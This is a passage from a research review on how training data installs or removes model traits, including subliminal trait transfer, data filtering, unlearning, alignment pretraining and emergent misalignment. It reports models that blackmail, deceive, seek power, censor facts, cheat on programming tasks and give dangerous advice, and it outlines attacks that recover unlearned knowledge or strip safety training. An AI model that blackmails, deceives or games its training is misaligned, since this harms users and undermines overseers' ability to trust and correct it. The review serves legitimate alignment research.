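A theorem explains part of this. Suppose that the student has starting weights θ and that the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of

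JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this movement with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. So the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. In this idealized case, nearly every document carries a little of the trait, so deleting a few cannot remove it.

The argument applies only if the two models start from the same weights, and the experiments show the same limit. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both came from the same checkpoint.

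The "unlikely" in the table reflects this limit, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The evidence is not conclusive. According to the *Nature* paper's abstract, transmission can also occur between "behaviourally matched" base models, and two Gemini models may resemble each other more than GPT-4.1 nano resembles Qwen. The traits in the study were also simple, and according to Nature Asia, the researchers consider it an open question how more complex traits might spread this way.

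Later work suggests the hidden signal has a fairly simple structure. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that in two open models the student learns a single steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) located much of the signal in a small share of the tokens. In one test with number lists, training on only 12% of the tokens transferred slightly more of the preference than training on all of them. Excluding those tokens from training left 14% of the usual effect, and replacing them with tokens sampled from an average of two teachers with opposite preferences left 6%. A subliminal trait can therefore be concentrated in a small share of the tokens even when no small group of documents contains it. But weakening the trait this way requires comparing teachers with different preferences,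 which a developer who has only the finished data may be unable to do.

Experiments with agents show that the effect of deleting a document can be hard to measure. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a language model checked 1,200 filtered records of agents at work and found one destructive action that the earlier filter had missed. Deleting that record did not reduce the transfer of destructive behavior, which averaged 35.5% before the deletion and 41.8% after. In one of the three training runs, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a large change after deleting one harmful record is probably due to chance, so small differences in other deletion experiments are hard to trust.

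### A replication with open models

An independent researcher has since repeated parts of the Gemini study with open models. In every case, the teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same source as OLMo's fine-tuning data. The student came from a different model family than the teacher, which makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation.

For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was a pretrained Qwen model. The teacher mattered here, unlike in the Gemini study, because the student became more negative than one trained on answers from Llama. This was true even after a filter deleted 1,011 answers with any sign of negative emotion. A stricter filter that deleted 1,988 answers reduced the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Most of the trait must therefore have come from answers that no judge had flagged.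 Removing answers that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not change how negative it was, so the trait did not come simply from the student identifying as Gemma and copying Gemma's reputation.

The teacher for blackmail was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every test. A Nemotron model trained on its answers blackmailed in 25.8% of tests, up from about 5%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 8.7%. This closely matches the Gemini result, though some of the trait remained. The transfer also depended on the student, since two smaller pretrained models trained on Gemma's answers showed almost no blackmail.

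The third trait was Chinese political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of politically sensitive questions. A small Llama model denied about 1% of these facts before training on Qwen's filtered answers and about 35% afterward. The filter had flagged and removed only four of 20,000 answers as sensitive, so the trait must have come from answers about other subjects. Follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be one source.

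The researcher then added 660 new prompts about China to the 20,000. When Qwen answered them, the student denied 48% of the facts. When the more honest Gemma 3 27B answered them, the student denied only about 5%, although Qwen had written all the other answers. The 660 honest answers made up about 3% of the training data. They were included from the start, so the experiment does not show how many would be needed to correct a model that has already learned the trait.

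## Removing what a model learned from ordinary pretraining text

The experiments on OLMo and Gemini changed the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining, which may have produced some of the traits. To test this, researchers have to repeat pretraining without part of the text. Even for a fairly small model, one run takes more than 15,000 hours of high-end chip time, so only a few groups have tried it.

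The clearest results concern removing knowledge, such as what a model can say about viruses or the capital of France. A method that works on knowledge may fail on a disposition such as flattery, which can appear in an answer on any subject. A model that lacks a fact gets certain questions wrong but otherwise behaves normally. Knowledge is also easier to trace, because a document usually has to mention a subject to teach it.

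### Filtering a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a model that knows little about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text (about 410 million documents), then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, much of it scientific (about 89 million documents). They trained one model on all of these documents and deleted some of them before training the others.

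The main filter deleted every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. This removed 8.42% of the web documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of those in the second stage (about 8.3 million). A milder version used the same list on the web text, but in the second stage a classifier reviewed each flagged document and deleted only 4.96% of that stage's documents.

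On a labeled test set, the word list caught 98% of the documents about the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this many false alarms because they wanted to miss as few relevant documents as possible.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biological knowledge related to such threats. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original test. They therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could all answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

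| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the second stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept half or slightly more of the original model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may be skill at taking such tests. Their general ability hardly changed, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

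O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. They fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers, the same collection the test's makers had drawn their questions from, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout the run, whereas attackers can undo most earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge.

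This resistance may partly reflect how much text it takes to learn a technical field. The attack used roughly 700 times as many tokens as the 250 documents that installed the gibberish backdoor. Relevance also mattered, since the model learned less from fine-tuning on the 80,000 deleted documents that the researchers' classifier rated most relevant than from the same amount of text from the papers. If knowledge takes that much good material to install, a model that never learned it will not pick it up by accident.

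Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. None of the defenses in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether false documents would strengthen the effect of filtering. They had a language model rewrite the papers with incorrect biology and mixed the results into the second stage of training. Overall, this worked no better than filtering alone, which was enough for this kind of knowledge.

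### Replacing the documents behind a single fact

Filtering out a whole subject meant deleting more than 40 million documents, many of them by mistake. *Rewriting History* examines how many documents a single fact depends on, using the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. Ai2 has published these models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data, so the researchers could return to an early checkpoint, change the next portion of the data and repeat that part of the training. They repeated 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one.

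The researchers chose exam-style questions that the model had first answered correctly at the end of that stretch of training. For each question, they searched the data for the 1,000 documents that best matched its keywords and replaced them with unrelated ones. They then compared the model retrained on the altered data with one that had repeated the same steps on the original data.

Even a model that knows nothing gets 25% to 28% of these questions right with a simple guessing strategy. The share of the knowledge that survived is therefore roughly

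(accuracy after replacement − guessing) / (original accuracy − guessing)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's figures:

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Original data | Documents replaced | Share of knowledge that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 78% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 34% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 70% |
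| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 75% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 36% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 46% |

The original accuracy is below 100% because repeating the same training exactly still gives slightly different results each time, apparently due to how the work is divided among chips.

Replacing 1,000 documents per question always reduced the model's knowledge but never eliminated it. Replacing 2,000 instead changed the result very little in early trials, so the remaining knowledge probably didn't come from documents just below the cutoff. Some knowledge remained partly because keyword search is a crude way to find sources. GPT-5 read samples of the best matches from the researchers' various search methods and judged that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the method.

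A second experiment used simpler facts, such as the capital of France, so the researchers could search for every document that mentions both "Paris" and "France". Replacing all of these changed at most 4.7% of the documents, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline. To suppress learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either name. Doing this for 62 to 362 facts at a time meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents in the stretch.

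Documents can help a model learn a fact without stating it. A page about the Louvre and another about French trains may both help a model connect Paris with France, even if neither mentions which city is the capital. Consistent with this, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that deleting all the documents labeled as evidence for a set of facts barely lowered accuracy on those facts.

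The experiment may overstate how hard removal is, because the researchers changed only a short, early stretch of pretraining and left in place whatever the model had learned from earlier documents. A filter that covers all of pretraining, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, does not have this problem. On the other hand, a fact the model missed in those 500 steps would probably appear again later in pretraining, so the results are better evidence of when a model learns something than of what a finished model would know.

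### Unlearning facts after training

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to remove the biological knowledge from a finished model with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject. This lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. But the same harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that had no effect on the filtered models quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, so the knowledge had evidently remained in the model.

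Information that unlearning seems to remove can often be recovered. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that even retraining a model on other, independent facts can bring the missing ones back. In one study the survey covers, attackers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material by adding optimized text to their prompts, without access to the model's weights.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well unlearning holds up against someone who only asks the model questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a standard set of biographies of 200 invented authors, then applied four unlearning algorithms to make it forget two of these people, about whom the set contains 40 questions.

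Unlearning seemed to work on ordinary questions. One measure compares the model's behavior with that of a model that never trained on the two authors, and 1 is a perfect match. Three of the four algorithms scored above 0.91 and the other scored 0.765. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the questions in eight ways. Some versions claimed authority, some asked the model to play a role, and others gave it a sentence to complete. If an attempt failed, the rewriting model revised it and tried again.

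A third model judged whether each answer revealed information the model was supposed to have forgotten. By this measure, the attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Unlearning therefore gave very little protection.

The figures probably overstate how much knowledge survived, because the judge counted any answer scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a leak. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions and agreed with seven. Two of the three errors were plausible but wrong answers counted as leaks. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the attack recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of a writer called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model never trained on text about this writer might well give the same answer, so the most useful comparison would be the attack's success rate on such a model.

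The facts were also synthetic, the model had only 3 billion parameters, and it had learned the biographies from a short fine-tuning run, not from text scattered across pretraining. It is unclear whether these conditions make unlearning easier or harder than it would be for real knowledge in a large model. Leakage also depended on how the questions were asked. When the researchers translated the plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the answers leaked anything, but they measured this by counting shared words, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

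*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), by another group, tried a simpler attack on the same 40 questions. The user first tells the model two true facts about the forgotten author and then asks the question. SimNPO, one of the algorithms Gupta and colleagues had tested, failed completely. After SimNPO unlearning, the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones slightly more than the original model's did (0.544 against 0.529). A newer method, EASE, leaked the least, so the weakness may not apply to every form of unlearning.

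*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) argues that the usual benchmarks also fail to check whether the model can still answer harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. An algorithm could therefore score well by making the model useless for a whole area of biology.

### Pretraining text about how AI systems behave

Much of the writing about AI on the web, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave that way, and then do so itself when someone tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data.

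They trained four versions of a model, using the same model size and web text as O'Brien and colleagues. The first version trained on the unfiltered text. For the second, they deleted most discussion of AI, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining text (about 38 million documents at the collection's average document length), and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The third and fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other language models. The third version's synthetic documents described AI systems that make harmful choices in risky situations, and the fourth's described systems that make good ones. There were about 7.5 million documents of each kind.

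The test consisted of 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned. A question might ask, for instance, whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, so they kept the other 1,503 apart to see whether any effect would carry over. All four models then went through the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

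| Pretraining text | Matching questions, before post-training | Matching questions, after | Separate questions, before | Separate questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

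Filtering reduced misalignment, so some of it came from text about AI. But adding 7.5 million good documents worked much better than removing five times as many documents, even though it left all the bad ones in the data. Doing both lowered the misalignment rate before post-training further, to 4.2% on the matching questions. After post-training, the rate was 15.6%, no better than with the good documents alone.

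Filtering's effect here was also less lasting than its effect on knowledge. On the matching questions, the filtered model started 14 percentage points below the unfiltered one and ended 4 points below. The effect of the biological filter, in contrast, lasted through 300 million tokens of training designed to undo it.

The results resemble those for the role-play prompts in the Gemini study, where removing the prompts did little to reduce blackmail, but keeping them and changing their answers eliminated it. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model had seen almost no examples of how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, which gives the model examples to imitate.

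The test has some weaknesses. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the unfiltered model was not far from that on the matching questions. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore be confusion, which documents about almost exactly these situations would clear up. Nobody wrote documents for the separate questions, so they partly address this objection, but they cover the same sort of danger in the same format. The four models differed little on general personality tests. Each model comes from a single run because pretraining is expensive.

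The kind of document mattered too. In other runs, Tice and colleagues tried about 29,000 short stories about a virtuous character and 5,219 pieces of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Neither worked nearly as well as the main documents, although the rewritten fiction contained more tokens than the synthetic documents they added at the same stage. They suggest the fiction was less effective because most of its text is plot and scenery, while the synthetic documents cover only what the AI does and why.

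### How many good documents it takes

A developer with a finished model can still continue pretraining it for a little longer. Tice and colleagues trained the unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 700,000 documents, judging by their average length). Misaligned choices on the matching questions fell from 44.7% to 0.9%. After post-training the rate was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% of the model that had trained on ten times as many of these documents from the start.

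This makes 700,000 an upper bound on the number of counter-examples needed for this behavior, at least on this test, and the true number may be far lower. When the researchers instead added the documents during the second stage of training and tested the model at intervals, it had usually reached its final rate early on. They did not look for the smallest number that works, and they list as an open question whether a fixed number might be enough, as it was for backdoors.

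Ordinary post-training was much less efficient. It included about 150,000 safety conversations and 26,000 safety comparisons but lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 10 points. This may be partly because the safety data dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, while the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The model with good documents throughout pretraining got slightly worse in post-training, going from 9.2% to 13.2%, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the same mismatch.

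Some dispositions can be changed by editing existing documents, without adding new ones. *Rewriting History* reports an experiment that reduced gender bias by changing single words. To measure the bias, the researchers gave the model sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. A biased model answers correctly more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. The researchers took the professions for which OLMo 2 showed this bias, found the documents that mentioned them, and switched every "he" to "she" or the reverse, depending on the stereotype. After retraining on the edited stretch of data, both models showed less bias, for both male and female stereotypes.

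The edits changed between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens. Switching the pronouns turned each stereotyped example into an example of the opposite pattern, much as new answers to the same prompts did in fine-tuning, whereas deleting the documents would only have removed the stereotyped examples. The test used only sentence pairs on which the model had already shown the bias, between 18 and 91 at a time, so it doesn't show how far the change would extend to ordinary conversation.

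### Bad text that makes later correction easier

The model with added documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterward it chose the misaligned action less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from work on toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to suppress later. The idea is that a model that has seen many examples of toxic language forms a clearer internal representation of it than a model that has seen few, which gives later training a more definite target.

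If this is right, filtering out bad examples can backfire. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies, this one and *Safety Pretraining* (2025), in which filtered models that had also gone through safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. They attacked models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make a model more resistant to fine-tuning, and did not protect it against prompts containing several examples of bad behavior.

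Filtering gives durable protection against biological knowledge but works less well against propensities such as toxicity. One possible explanation is that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, while a propensity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model can't work out the details of a laboratory method it has never read about, but it can easily produce an insult because it knows the words and has seen people being angry in all kinds of text.

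That distinction seems broadly right, but "small subset" needs qualification. In *Rewriting History*, a large part of the data supported even facts as simple as a capital city. The biological filter may have worked because it was so broad. It deleted every document with two suspicious terms, which also removed much of the surrounding biology from which a model might have pieced together an answer. An equally broad filter for rudeness or flattery would have to remove a large share of what people write to each other.

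The evidence that bad examples help is also mixed. When Tice and colleagues added the documents about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The documents helped only when they were included throughout pretraining, and the resulting rate of 27% was still twice that of the model trained on good examples. Post-training may not explain all of the improvement. The model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in the second stage of pretraining, while it was still training on new documents about misaligned AI, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

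## Broad dispositions that a few examples can install or reverse

Breadth alone does not make a disposition hard to remove. The traits of OLMo and Gemini were broad and hard to filter out. Emergent misalignment is also broad, appearing across unrelated subjects without a trigger, but OpenAI reversed it with far fewer examples than it had used to install it.

### Misalignment from insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes had this effect. Betley and colleagues suspected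 that the model becomes misaligned only when nothing but bad intent explains the assistant's answers.

The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions selected afterward for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts and found the effect again in GPT-4o. But only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one.

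Fewer than 6,000 bad examples can cause misalignment. In OpenAI's follow-up study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared with 1,500 bad health answers among 4,500 good ones, and with 4,500 insecure code answers among 1,500 secure ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, had learned at least 93% of the coding task after about 1,000 examples but became broadly misaligned only later.

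A version with a trigger needs far fewer examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When a later prompt asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

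### Reversing it with good examples

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on correct examples. After 35 updates on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. After 35 updates on good health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. Each update used four examples, for a total of 140, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. All three totals are far below the 6,000 insecure examples that installed the misalignment.

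The health result is surprising because good medical answers have nothing to do with insecure code. Backdoors, by contrast, mostly survived training on unrelated clean data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of retraining more widely in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. They built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They misaligned models on bad answers from one dataset, then retrained them on good answers from each of the 12. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero. This is evidence that the subject matters little, but each dataset had about 4,100 training prompts, so it doesn't show that a hundred examples are enough.

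Wang and colleagues attribute both the misalignment and its easy reversal to personas, the characters a model learns in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, to compare GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character and its other behaviors. A few good examples can then weaken it.

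Later studies support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant directions in a model before any misaligned version of it existed, so they are not just a by-product of the bad fine-tuning.

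Another view is that bad fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, though they caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

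### Whether the misalignment is really gone

On a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that every kind of misbehavior decreased with retraining, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 updates, or about 720 examples. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the narrow habit that caused it than secure code examples do.

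Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the bad training data. They took a misaligned GPT-4o and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% were misaligned. That was ten times the ordinary rate, but only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs).

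Mixing the chat examples with the insecure code from the start worked much worse. With the Python instruction, 25.0% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, and 22.3% were when only 20% was. Without the instruction, the rate was below 0.4% even with the 90% mixture. The chat examples apparently taught the model to confine its misbehavior to coding contexts, much as clean lists for other users taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer only Michael in German. Good examples seem to remove far more when they come afterward, since the 6,000 insecure examples followed by 10,000 chats also made up more than a third of the total.

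Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. Counter-examples from one setting may therefore do little to reduce misalignment in another.

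Flaws in the data can also make the number of examples needed look small. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky answers to financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on risky ones again. About 40 safe examples appeared to realign the model, and the second round of risky answers failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Answer length might have affected OpenAI's count too, although OpenAI got nearly the same result with code and health advice.

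### How easily refusal training comes undone

Developers use a lot of data to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues, for example, used roughly 150,000 safety conversations. Yet Microsoft (2026) removed the safety training of 15 models using a single prompt, and Xie and colleagues (2025) had already done something similar by overfitting models to ten harmless examples. A disposition built from a large post-training set can therefore be reversed by very few counter-examples.

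One likely reason is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found in 2024. A model usually continues an answer the way it began, whether by refusing or agreeing to help, so later training can undo much of the disposition by changing only how answers begin. Refusal was also the only trait that filtering clearly reduced in Rosser and Lee's OLMo study.

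### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a model under further training gives up what it learned from small datasets much faster than what it learned from large ones. Pretraining data is far larger than post-training data, so the model drifts back toward its pretrained behavior. The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text:

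1. A computer can store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives it. Training a model to predict a dataset better therefore also compresses that dataset better.
2. Suppose that training in stages amounts to compressing all the datasets together. Since the model has a limited size, it can capture the common patterns in the combined data but not every detail.
3. The probability of each pattern in the combined data is an average weighted by size. If D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data, and p₁ and p₂ the pattern's probabilities in each, the combined probability is (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|). The larger dataset dominates.
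4. Now add a third dataset that is small even compared with D₂. The model compresses both older datasets less well, but its compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor of the order of |D₁| / |D₂|.

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. The same force stretches the weaker spring more.

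Researchers tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model moves back toward its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training toward the earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and others were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

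The other prediction, rebound, is that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then leveled off. The pattern was the same for positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

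### Objections and newer tests

The theorem supports less than the name "elasticity" suggests. It predicts that the fit to both older datasets gets worse, at different speeds. That explains why a model loses its alignment first, but not why it would return to its pretrained state. The theorem also describes a model that learns from all the data together, whereas developers train in stages, and the latest stage strongly affects behavior whatever its size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a particular distribution of patterns in the data, and that they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

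The backward and forward runs trained on different answers, so the backward runs may have had lower loss because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers. In the rebound tests, the second dataset taught the opposite behavior, so it is hard to separate a return to the pretrained state from the effect of the new data.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate these. They divide the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. In a simplified case, the rebound force at a given point in an answer is

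rebound = −s × C₊ + (1 − s) × C₋

Here s is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned. C₊ measures how concentrated the model's choice of next token is among aligned answers, and C₋ does the same for misaligned ones. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the next token is always the same and is small if many tokens are possible. A negative result pushes the model toward misalignment. Some invented values show how it works:

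| State of the model | s | C₊ | C₋ | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, with varied answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Aligned, with near-identical answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.44 |
| Misaligned, with near-identical answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.44 |

This formula does not include the size of the pretraining data. The force works against whichever kind of answer dominates, and it is stronger when those answers are all alike. Misaligned models should therefore be as unstable as aligned ones. Huang and colleagues found this in misaligned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which returned to normal after a few updates on harmless data, however long the bad training had lasted.

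Huang and colleagues also trained models on four safety datasets, ranging from a single refusal template to answers in many styles. The models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This is better evidence of rebound than the original tests, because these instructions did not teach unsafe behavior. Still, the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their results fit the theory but do not confirm it. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

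*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), by other researchers, extends the original account to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger the return.

### Returning to an earlier state or moving to a new one

Elasticity suggests that returning a model to an earlier state differs from moving it to a new one. OpenAI's good examples returned GPT-4o to how it behaved before it was trained on insecure code, and removing refusals returns a model toward its pretrained state. In both cases, the model had already learned the earlier behavior through far more extensive training, so it had little to learn from the new examples.

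Most of the OLMo traits were different because the model already had them before fine-tuning. Removing them meant creating a version of the assistant without them for the first time.

Further training can change a model's disposition, but the change may partly fade. Tice and colleagues briefly trained a model further on documents about well-behaved AI, and it lost about a third of its improvement during ordinary post-training.

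The distinction is not a strict rule. In the Gemini study, 540 answers were enough to determine whether the model would blackmail, and neither outcome was a return to an earlier assistant. GPT-4o had never been a malicious assistant, but a few thousand examples turned it into one. If Wang and colleagues are right, pretraining had already taught it that character, so an "earlier state" would have to include characters that a model has learned but doesn't normally play. That definition could fit any quick change, because someone can always claim that the model had already learned the new behavior.

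A fair test has to compare models that behave alike but have different histories. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as they had originally, and then trained them toward the behavior again. The longer a model had first been trained toward the behavior, the faster it relearned it. This held for safety, the tone of film reviews, and emergent misalignment. A model that has returned to good behavior therefore still differs from one that was never misaligned, and a few updates on bad data can make it fully misaligned again.

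## Why adding and deleting need different numbers of documents

Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with 250 documents, whereas Rosser and Lee deleted a quarter of a model's fine-tuning data and most traits kept much of their strength. Even a very simple learner would show a gap like this. A trigger is rare, so nearly all the evidence about how to respond to it comes from the documents that contain it. An ordinary request resembles a huge number of documents, so adding or removing a few hundred hardly changes the response.

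### A counting model

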